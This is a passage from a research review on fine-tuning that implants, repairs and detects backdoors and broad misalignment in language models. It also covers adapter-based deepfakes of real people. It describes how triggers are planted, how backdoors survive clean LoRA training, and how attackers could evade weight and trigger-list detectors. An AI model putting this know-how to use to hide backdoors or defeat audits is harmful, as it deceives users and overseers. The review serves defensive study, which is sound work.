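Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a misaligned model returns to the tendencies it had before assistant training. They compared the scores of the pre-trained model's and the misaligned model's answers to the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.30 on both of their larger question sets, so the pre-trained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. The misaligned model had therefore not simply returned to its earlier tendencies.

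The model's internal states were more informative than its answers. A simple statistical model used the states that each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. Some of this predictive power may only reflect the subject of the question, since certain questions tend to get harmful answers from almost any model.

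Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But the initial score did not predict the gap between the results of training on insecure and secure code (−0.15, not significant). Well-aligned models may have more alignment to lose from any fine-tuning.

### Whether the explanation is circular

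A skeptic can object that the explanation "it was already there" fits any outcome. If ten examples remove a model's refusals, compliance was already there, and if an unauthorized action takes 750 examples, that behavior was not. The number of examples is then both the evidence for the claim and what the claim is supposed to explain. Excess description length does not fully avoid this circularity, because researchers can compute it only after a training run.

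Testing the claim requires a measure of what a model contains that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning result. Greenblatt and colleagues propose that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. Such a prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. The password meets this standard, so their experiment could have counted against the claim. The cases where recovery failed showed that having an ability isn't always enough for fine-tuning to recover it.

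The experiment on invented characters goes further because it has a comparison group. Before training the adapters, one can predict that the second behavior should appear only in models trained on the documents. The prompting results suggest a way to make such predictions for an unfamiliar model. Before any adapter training, a model trained on documents about Ducky discouraged friendships in 45% of answers when prompted only to talk like a rubber duck.

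The toxic persona feature is weaker evidence in this respect because Wang and colleagues identified it by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Others can now test it on new training data. Model size is also known in advance, but it only indirectly indicates what a model has learned.

Li and colleagues used only the base model and the training data to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. They computed the base model's internal state for each test prompt and measured its distance from the average state for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same prompts before fine-tuning. They don't specify in the main text whether the training was low-rank.

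The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the layer with the best result for each model, though the correlation also appeared at many other layers. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which by itself could leave more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no strong relationship of this kind.

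They take the result as evidence against a general evil persona. When they told the original models to act evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, but it was −0.66 for one model and 0.69 for another. A persona could also become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The result therefore counts against a persona that affects every prompt equally, but does not rule out a persona altogether.

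None of these predictions concerns the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues varied that number but had no matched model without the ability. Hahm and colleagues did have one, but they used a fixed number of examples. An experiment combining the two designs would train adapters on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of the same behavior, in one model trained on documents about it and in a matched model that was not. If few examples suffice because they select something already present, the model trained on the documents should need far fewer than the other.

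Prompting can show that a behavior is present, but if it fails to, a few fine-tuning examples might still bring the behavior out. Without the password, for example, a password-locked model performs like the weak model it imitates, so a tester who doesn't know the password could easily conclude that the ability is missing.

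## Experiments on how long an implanted behavior lasts

If a few examples can bring out a behavior because the model already contains it, a few different examples should be able to suppress it again. Consistent with this, training on a single example can repair a model's damaged refusals. But this repair targets the behavior directly, and developers often train a model further for unrelated reasons. Unrelated training removes backdoors slowly and unreliably. Targeted repair is usually quick, but its effect does not always last.

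### Further training on clean data

Clean data does not contain the trigger, so the loss on that data does not depend on what the model does when the trigger appears. During training on clean data, a backdoor can therefore fade only as a side effect of weight changes made for other reasons.

Souly and colleagues measured this side effect with their language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the trigger's success rate fell slowly.

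How quickly a backdoor faded depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the altered texts into the earlier batches. Of three backdoors that all started near 100%, one fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which mixture produces the most lasting backdoor.

In another run, they inserted five batches of altered texts near the end of pretraining. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps of clean training. This means it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so the last part of the backdoor takes longest to disappear.

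Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the five altered batches, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training soon eliminated most of these false activations, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Souly and colleagues note that this favors an attacker who plants a backdoor early, because testers are less likely to set it off by accident.

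A backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct faded more completely. When all the altered examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterward (about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32) brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many altered examples the model had seen. The two experiments used different data, learning rates and behaviors, so they do not show that backdoors from fine-tuning are weaker in general.

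### Why a clean adapter can leave a backdoor in place

A company may download a model that already contains a backdoor and train an adapter on its own clean data. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied this situation in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. To plant each backdoor, they fully fine-tuned the model for three passes on data with 1,500 altered examples. The trigger, either the letters "mn" or a sentence about watching a 3D movie, made the model choose a fixed label.

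The next step was clean training on a different dataset. The table gives the success rate of the sentence trigger afterward.

| Model | Movie reviews, full fine-tuning | Movie reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full fine-tuning | Product reviews, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.2% | 100% | 27.7% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4% | 87.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 100% |

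Luong and Chen took these figures from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. LoRA left every backdoor largely intact, while full fine-tuning removed only some. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time after either method.

Luong and Chen argue that the size of the weight change matters more than LoRA's low rank, which researchers have usually blamed. They analyze a simplified model in which a single matrix W turns an input into a score for each label. Let σ_W and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W and of the adapter's product BA. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input.

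When the trigger is present, W gives the attacker's label a lead of b·σ_W over the correct one, where b is a fraction between 0 and 1. The adapter, multiplied by its scaling factor s = α/r, gives the correct label a lead of at least s(g − t)σ_Δ. Here g measures how strongly the adapter favors the correct label on a clean input, and t how much the trigger can disturb this. If g is larger than t, the correct label wins when

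s > b·σ_W / ((g − t)·σ_Δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ_W is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, and both b and g − t are 0.5. The scaling factor then has to exceed 40. Luong and Chen's settings, which are typical, give a factor of 1 or 2.

Their measurements on BERT and RoBERTa are consistent with this explanation, since the adapters' largest singular values were far smaller than those of the original weights. They also raised the scaling factor of a trained LLaMA adapter. The backdoor stayed almost intact at first, then weakened sharply past a certain point. At a factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell too.

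LLaMA's backdoor still worked every time after LoRA, even though the model started at about 51% accuracy on movie reviews, close to guessing. This makes Luong and Chen's further suggestion, that clean training produces only small changes because the model can already do most of the task, less convincing. The suggestion fits BERT better, since it classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any clean training.

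They also propose a modified form of LoRA that randomly masks some of the original weights during training, discourages the adapter from reusing the original weights' patterns, and enlarges the finished adapter in the top three layers. This reduced the success rates to 17% or less on both kinds of reviews. But on the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

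These are the best results from several runs, and the method can be sensitive to its settings. For LLaMA on movie reviews, masking 5% of the weights instead of 10% left a success rate of 54%. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, so they have no direct way to choose the right setting.

### Repairing backdoors and misaligned models

Targeted repair needs much less data. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method to repair two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger. The repair examples paired German questions with English answers, which discouraged the switch and could be written without knowing the trigger. About 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. For the Pythia backdoor, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero.

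Such results don't guarantee that a repair will work on other backdoors, because attackers can design some backdoors to survive later training.

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples can also suppress broad misalignment. After training on thousands of examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. They report that even harmless data unrelated to alignment can have this effect.

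The repair data can differ from the data that caused the damage. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote good and harmful answers to the same prompts in 12 categories, which combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Each category had 4,100 training prompts. They trained adapters on harmful answers from one category, then trained each misaligned model on good answers from every category in turn.

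Misalignment had spread most strongly to prompts that shared the task of the harmful data, but realignment was less selective. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, good answers from most categories brought misalignment close to zero on a test covering 29 subjects, regardless of which category had caused it.

Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models either on an aligned teacher model's answers or to match its token probabilities, using prompts that were not specifically about safety. This brought alignment close to its original level. Training aligned models on misaligned teachers transferred the teachers' behavior less completely. Misaligned teachers based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, while their students reached 57.6% to 71.5%.

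Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes the return to alignment easier. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers removed harmful answers from the misaligned teachers' text. But a gap also appeared when the students wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored their tokens.

### Forty examples and the length of the answers

An unusually fast repair may depend on some incidental feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The data contained 6,000 questions, each with a bad answer and a good one. Each phase of the rank-32 training lasted about 700 steps, or roughly one pass over the data.

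With both adapters, the misaligned model recovered within about 40 good examples. Another round of bad advice did not make it misaligned again, so the repair seemed to give it lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, bad advice could make the repaired model misaligned again. They also report in the abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, although a figure caption still describes realignment soon after the change. Forty is therefore a poor estimate of how many examples a repair needs.

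Length could matter in at least two ways. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to give long, careful answers, which made short, reckless advice less likely.

The extra training from long answers can't explain every quick repair, because the single refusal that restored safety in earlier experiments was short.

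### Repairs that survive renewed training

A model can pass every test after a repair and still relapse easily. To compare how well repairs last, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) implanted two behaviors in models, repaired the models in several ways, and then trained them again (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*). They used rank-32 adapters for the implants and the main repairs.

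The first behavior was broad misalignment. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein had found no significant effect in the same model, but they used a different test and training procedure.

The repair set contained 500 safety prompts with answers by Claude Opus 4.6, averaging about 300 words. It worked better than 500 examples from either of two public safety datasets. Supervised repair made three passes over the repair set, or about 47 gradient steps.

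He and colleagues also used GRPO, which reinforces answers whose reward is above the average for their prompt. After a partial repair, nearly all the answers are good and earn similar rewards, so the model has little left to learn from. Their own method, PEARL, therefore also makes the model continue bad answers that the misaligned model gave earlier. It cuts each answer off at a random point within the first 256 tokens and rewards only the continuation.

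As an invented example, suppose one of four continuations recovers and gets a reward of +1, while the other three get −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The recovery's advantage is therefore 1.5/0.87, or about 1.7, and the advantage of each of the others is about −0.6. The update makes the recovery more likely and the other three less likely.

After the repairs, He and colleagues trained the models on insecure code again. The dataset has 6,000 examples, so 18,000 presumably means three passes through it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

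| Starting model | Before renewed training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Repaired with supervised safety training | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Same, with recoveries from bad beginnings | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

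The GRPO and PEARL models in the table first had one pass of supervised repair. After the same 18,000 examples, all the repaired models were less misaligned than the original model (first row), so even the weaker repairs had added some resistance. Giving the original model the same 500 safety examples would show whether this resistance comes from repairing a misaligned model or from additional safety training alone.

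The table overstates PEARL's advantage over GRPO, because PEARL sampled up to three times as many answers. In another comparison, without the supervised pass, both methods sampled 24 answers per prompt. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the GRPO model was misaligned 1.5% of the time and the PEARL model 0.1%. Much of the durability therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning in general, and less from the bad beginnings.

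GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the answers during training and judged them afterward, so the models could have learned to satisfy that specific judge. However, three other judges also rated far fewer of PEARL's answers as misaligned. At 18,000 examples, their rates were 0.5% or less for PEARL and 13% to 17% for supervised repair.

### A backdoor that came back

The second behavior He and colleagues implanted was a backdoor. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of these came with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had endorsed it, and the sample reply gave that answer. They then measured how often a hint made a model switch to the wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after three passes over the data.

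This time the repair could target the trigger, using 1,000 questions with misleading hints, paired with honest reasoning and correct answers. Three supervised passes cut the rate in GPT-OSS-20B to 5.9%, and PEARL cut it to 2.0%. After training on 500 more examples of following hints, the rates were 7.5% and 5.8%, and after 2,000 they were 35.5% and 21.8%.

None of the repairs of this backdoor in GPT-OSS-20B withstood 2,000 new examples. On Qwen3-4B, supervised repair held up better than PEARL after the same number of examples, so the best method depends on the model as well as the behavior.

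A failed repair can also produce a low rate. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted replies less likely, produced the lowest rate of all on Qwen3-4B, 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. The rate was low because the model had lost the ability to answer properly, not because it had learned to ignore hints.

Ordinary training could weaken a repair, just as it could weaken a backdoor. He et al. trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of following hints rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised repair and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. Broad misalignment did not return under the same kind of training, and in the model with supervised repair it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

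Clean training on reasoning examples unexpectedly nearly removed a backdoor from Qwen3-4B, in contrast to the LoRA results of Luong and Chen. After GRPO without supervised preparation, the model followed hints 74.8% of the time and answered only 25.1% of ordinary questions correctly. After the reasoning examples, it followed hints 5.2% of the time and answered 50.8% of ordinary questions correctly. The examples may have taught the model to work through each question, which competes with copying a hinted answer.

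### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Developers sometimes train models on text that earlier versions wrote, and each round might strengthen an unwanted trait. In repeated fine-tuning experiments, Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or decayed, except under preference optimization.

The supervised loss suggests why traits seldom grow. If a model with probabilities p trains on a large sample of its own replies, the average gradient of their log probabilities is

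Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = 0

The sum covers the probabilities of every possible reply y, so it always equals 1. On average, the samples therefore don't push the model in any direction, although chance differences in a small sample can still shift it. If each round instead starts from a fresh copy of the original model, training moves that copy toward the previous round's model. Matching that model perfectly would keep the trait at the same strength, and incomplete training would weaken it.

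Preference optimization has no such stopping point, because its basic loss keeps falling as the favored reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the favored replies show more of a trait than the rejected ones, repeated rounds can push the model further toward that trait.

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer across repeated attempts or reworded questions. Africa and Mani found that it can entrench a bad trait. A model that reliably flatters users is also consistent, so agreement between its answers doesn't show that it behaves well.

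Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 70% of the time, and training replaces each answer with the majority answer from five attempts. The majority answer is then sycophantic 84% of the time. If the model learns to match that rate, another round raises it to 97%. A trait that starts at 30% would fall to 16% in the first round. This kind of training strengthens whatever the model already does most often, so it can either remove an implanted trait or make it appear in nearly every answer.

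### Detachable and merged adapters

If an adapter is still a separate file, a user can remove its behavior without any training by detaching it, but this also removes any useful skill it provided.

Detaching an adapter removes a behavior only when the behavior is in the adapter. In Luong and Chen's experiments, the backdoor was in the original weights and the clean adapter was on top, so detaching the adapter would restore the backdoored model. Likewise, if a developer suppresses a behavior with a second adapter, anyone who can detach that adapter can bring the behavior back.

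A user who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the merged model. Apart from rounding errors, the difference in each matrix will have a rank no higher than the adapter's, which strongly suggests that an adapter was merged. Full fine-tuning after the merge would usually hide this low-rank pattern, and returning to the base model would then also discard what the model learned in that later training.

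Subtracting only the original adapter would keep the later changes, but the result could be unpredictable. The later training adjusted the weights with the adapter in place, so those adjustments may not work properly without it.

None of these experiments compares a merged adapter with the same adapter left separate. In principle, merging should not make a behavior more durable, because the two versions compute the same outputs. They also give later training the same starting point if a developer freezes all the existing weights and trains a new adapter. Durability can differ if later training changes the old adapter directly, because this may overwrite the weights that produce the behavior.

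### Whether fewer examples make a behavior easier to remove

Few experiments directly test whether a behavior implanted with fewer examples is easier to remove, and the available evidence gives this idea little support. Zhang and colleagues needed only one refusal to repair models, whether the models had been trained on 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the backdoor regardless of how many altered examples had implanted it. About 100 repair examples greatly weakened the backdoors in their two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, which had been trained on 90 and 180 altered examples.

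Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples after training on 100 ordinary examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 ordinary ones. Restoring refusals may take more safety examples after more training, but these results do not show that ten would have failed after training on 5,000.

In the Llama runs, 20 altered examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that later harmless data did not fully remove, whereas the same 20 examples at the end failed to implant one. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference, but suggest that the earlier harmless training somehow made the backdoor harder to learn.

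Behaviors implanted with fewer examples often start out weaker, which makes it hard to compare how long they last. A fair test would begin with equal success rates. The three Pythia backdoors started at nearly equal rates, but they differed in how the altered texts were spread across batches, and their ranking by success rate changed during clean training.

How long an implanted behavior lasts may depend more on the size of the weight change than on the number of examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that their GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoors may have been easier to weaken because OpenAI's service probably trains relatively few weights. In Luong and Chen's simplified model, a small adapter can give the attacker's label only a small lead, so a second adapter of similar size might reverse it. But a few examples can also produce a large change if training makes many passes over them or uses a high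 learning rate. The number of original examples would then be a poor predictor of how much training it takes to remove the behavior.

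## Cheap customization in use: shared adapters, detection and rules

The best-documented misuse of small adapters outside the laboratory involves image models, where LoRA works the same way as in language models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the published models that had been customized to make pictures of real people.

### Shared models of real people

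Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times, and 80% of the models carried a LoRA tag. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 customized versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger host. They identified 2,083 models of real people from names and descriptions, and 96% of these depicted women. They excluded models with few downloads, so the percentage describes the more popular ones. They generated no images for ethical reasons, so their evidence of sexual use comes from the uploaders' labels. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only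 0.2% "nude", perhaps to stay within the site's rules.

Many creators reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, though some of the most popular models used about 200. Guidance on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 for a Flux adapter. One video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end consumer card has. We can't tell from these reports and tutorials how good a likeness 20 pictures give, because that would take an experiment that varies the number of pictures.

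Twenty pictures also contain far more information than 20 short replies, so the count isn't directly comparable with the counts for language models. The reason so few examples are enough is probably similar, though. The base model can already draw faces, bodies and clothing, and the adapter only has to add one person's appearance.

Uploads of celebrity models rose sharply after the release of Flux in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December. A few of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded such models were responsible for many of them. One account had published 975, while about half had published only one each. Banning the most active accounts would therefore slow the supply but not end it.

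The hosts' rules in December 2024 did not prevent this trade. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it shows, yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people on the site, none with any mention of consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not explicitly prohibit models of them. An uploader could comply with the wording of that rule by advertising a model with modest sample pictures, even if users went on to make suggestive ones. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better, and the researchers found no models that broke it. They recommend that hosts require evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person.

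### Testing an adapter for hidden triggers

You can usually tell what an image adapter is for from its name and a few sample pictures. Nothing comparable reveals the backdoor in a language adapter, which can still do well on every test of its advertised task. Lelle tested two ways a buyer might find a backdoor without knowing the trigger, using the adapters that label prompts as benign or as hijacking attempts.

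The behavioral test starts from a list of phrases that might be triggers. The tester puts each phrase p in front of known hijacking attempts and records r_p, the share that the adapter then labels benign. Two numbers summarize the results. One is the mean of r_p over all the phrases, and the other is

gap = (highest r_p) − (mean of r_p)

A large gap means that some phrase has an unusually strong effect, while a high mean suggests that many phrases do. The table shows results on Qwen 2.5 1.5B for 21 phrases, including the real trigger.

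| Altered examples in training | Highest r_p | Mean of r_p | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 21 |
| 20 | 53% | 9% | 44 |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| 50 | 100% | 32% | 68 |

Lelle then applied the test to 34 adapters, four of them clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 altered examples, and set the threshold just above the highest clean score. When Lelle removed the real trigger from the list, the gap still identified all 30 backdoors. The list still contained five other RFC citations, and these backdoors respond to almost any RFC citation. With all RFC citations removed, the gap identified 25 of the 30 and the mean identified 26. Every adapter the test missed had been trained with 15 to 19 altered examples, too few for a reliable backdoor.

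The same threshold also correctly sorted adapters for two other base models: one clean and six altered for Qwen 2.5 7B, and one clean and three altered for Llama 3.2 1B. Two clean adapters are too few to estimate reliably how often the test would raise a false alarm.

More seriously, the test depends on which phrases are on the list. When the trigger was a longer phrase made of common English words, nothing on the list resembled it, and the gap did not reveal the backdoor. The two-label task also makes testing unusually easy, because the model can only respond to a hijacking attempt with the right label or the wrong one. With a chat model, the tester would also have to guess what the backdoor does, such as switching languages or writing insecure code.

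### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Lelle's other test avoids both kinds of guessing because it never runs the model. Each of the adapter's 196 products BA gets a score for its typical size,

s = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in · d_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This makes s the root-mean-square entry of the matrix. The test then takes the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices, which measures how unevenly the adapter changes different parts of the model. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

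| Base model | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | Altered adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | Altered adapters above every clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.578 to 0.632 | 0.573 to 0.642 | 8 of 19 |

On the smaller model the separation was perfect but narrow, with the lowest altered adapter only 1% above the highest clean one. This is unlikely to be luck, even though Lelle tried 19 statistics, because a random ordering of 34 adapters would put the four clean ones at the bottom about once in 46,000 tries. It is less clear whether the statistic detects backdoors specifically. The altered examples give hijacking attempts the label that the rest of the data teaches the model to avoid, and any data that is hard to fit might change the weights more unevenly. Training adapters with 25 added examples that are hard to fit but harmless would test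 this.

The test failed on the larger model. A randomly chosen altered adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No other statistic exceeded 70%. Weak backdoors do not explain the failure. Some altered adapters had them, because the group included runs with as few as three altered examples, but adapters trained with 15 altered examples had reliable backdoors and still had the same average score as the clean adapters.

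The random seed affected the score more than the backdoor did. Changing the seed moved the score by up to 0.064 in the table's units when the number of altered examples was fixed, while changing that number with the seed fixed moved it by at most 0.027. A buyer who downloads only one adapter cannot separate the two effects.

The threshold also depends on the rank. The threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adapter's settings file lists its rank, so a tester could set a threshold for each rank, but would need clean reference adapters for every combination of rank and base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic failed, while several others separated three clean adapters from three altered ones. This is weak evidence, because each statistic would have a 1 in 20 chance of ordering the six adapters that way even if it were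 uninformative.

To find out where the backdoor acts, Lelle ran the smaller model with a backdoored adapter on 30 inputs containing the trigger and replaced some of its internal outputs with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing one kind of attention output never brought the rate below 47%. This comparison used a single pair of adapters. On the larger model, the most successful detection statistic also concentrated on feed-forward matrices, but it caught only 9 of the 19 altered adapters without a false alarm.

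All these tests assume the attacker isn't trying to defeat them. Someone who controls the training could pick a trigger unlike the phrases on any public list, or add a penalty that keeps the matrices' sizes even.

### Traces in a model's internal states

A buyer who has the base model can also compare how it and the fine-tuned model process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's internal states for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. To interpret this average, they translated it into the words it most strongly suggested, and they also added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's states while that model answered ordinary prompts.

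Although the web texts did not concern finance, the suggested words for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks" and "options". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

An agent running on GPT-5 received this material and had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The 33 models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game that involved hiding a word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The main text doesn't specify whether the training was low-rank. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

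| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| The differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model with a false belief about baking, the agent received a 2 for naming the topic, even if it never found the wrong oven temperature. The method would more often give an investigator a lead than identify the specific behavior.

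Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's states that lies along the difference between the two models with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

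More varied training data weakened the traces, as expected if overfitting causes them. The researchers mixed different amounts of web text into a fixed set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace with 4,000 added texts, but its false beliefs also became weaker. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

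This makes the method less useful against someone who wants to hide what they trained into a model. The standard recipe for implanting false beliefs already mixes in an equal amount of ordinary web text, so anyone who follows it would obscure the trace without meaning to. Very small fine-tunes may also be hard to read. In an adapter with 25 altered examples among 546 clean ones, the most visible trace would probably be the advertised task. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 33 models had a backdoor of this kind.

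### Controls at the point of training

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can intervene earlier than a buyer can, because it receives the data before training and runs the training itself. The most obvious control is to screen the uploaded examples. Screening can catch openly harmful material, but much of the damage comes from data that looks innocent, such as everyday instructions or lists of numbers.

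The subject of harmful training data is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, each on 300 harmful examples from one of three datasets, two about code and one general. The general dataset weakened the model's refusals of harmful coding requests the most, with attack success rates of 92% to 98% on three tests. A service that checked training data only for malware would have accepted it.

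Screening must be even stricter to stop backdoors. Whether a backdoor is implanted depends mostly on the absolute number of altered examples, so a filter that removes most of them may still fail to prevent the backdoor if a few dozen get through.

Requiring a minimum number of examples doesn't help much either. OpenAI's minimum was ten, and ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A much higher minimum would inconvenience honest customers more than attackers, who could pad their data with harmless examples without weakening a backdoor much.

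Tests after training measure directly how the model behaves. A fixed set of a few hundred harmful requests would catch most models that had stopped refusing them, whatever the cause. It would miss a backdoor unless the set happened to include the trigger, and it could also miss broad misalignment.

A provider can also change the training itself. Tian and colleagues designed the SafeHold method after noticing that damaged models often begin to refuse and then comply. They examined 32 harmful requests for which a fine-tuned model gave a refusal opening a probability above 90%. The model still went on to produce harmful content in 22 cases, so protecting only the first words of a refusal is not enough.

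SafeHold relies on eight fixed safety prompts that the provider prepares in advance, along with a frozen copy of the original model. Each training update pursues the customer's task and two additional goals:

- On the safety prompts, the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply should stay close to those of the frozen copy. This covers the whole vocabulary, not only words of refusal.
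- The model should assign a high probability to every token of a complete refusal.

The method lowered attack success rates by an average of 72 percentage points compared with unprotected fine-tuning on the same harmful data, and outperformed five other defenses by 24 to 71 points. The protected models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their success rate on programming problems was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the unprotected models.

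SafeHold needs only eight prompts, which is consistent with the experiments in which a few examples restored lost refusals. But those prompts don't contain an attacker's trigger, so SafeHold doesn't obviously protect against a backdoor that makes the model comply only when the trigger appears.

These controls work only where a provider runs the training, and one of the largest such services is closing. OpenAI no longer admits new users to its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified existing users on May 7, 2026, and their customized models will run until it retires the base models. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer's post on the company's forum, quotes an email that gives active customers until January 6, 2027, to start new training jobs. The software company Tessl reports that customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini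 through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Closing a fine-tuning service prevents its misuse, but customers who still want a customized model may turn to open-weight models and train an adapter without anyone screening the data or testing the result.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The European Union's AI Act could in principle reach people who modify open models. It puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops a broadly capable model and places it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, they must also evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

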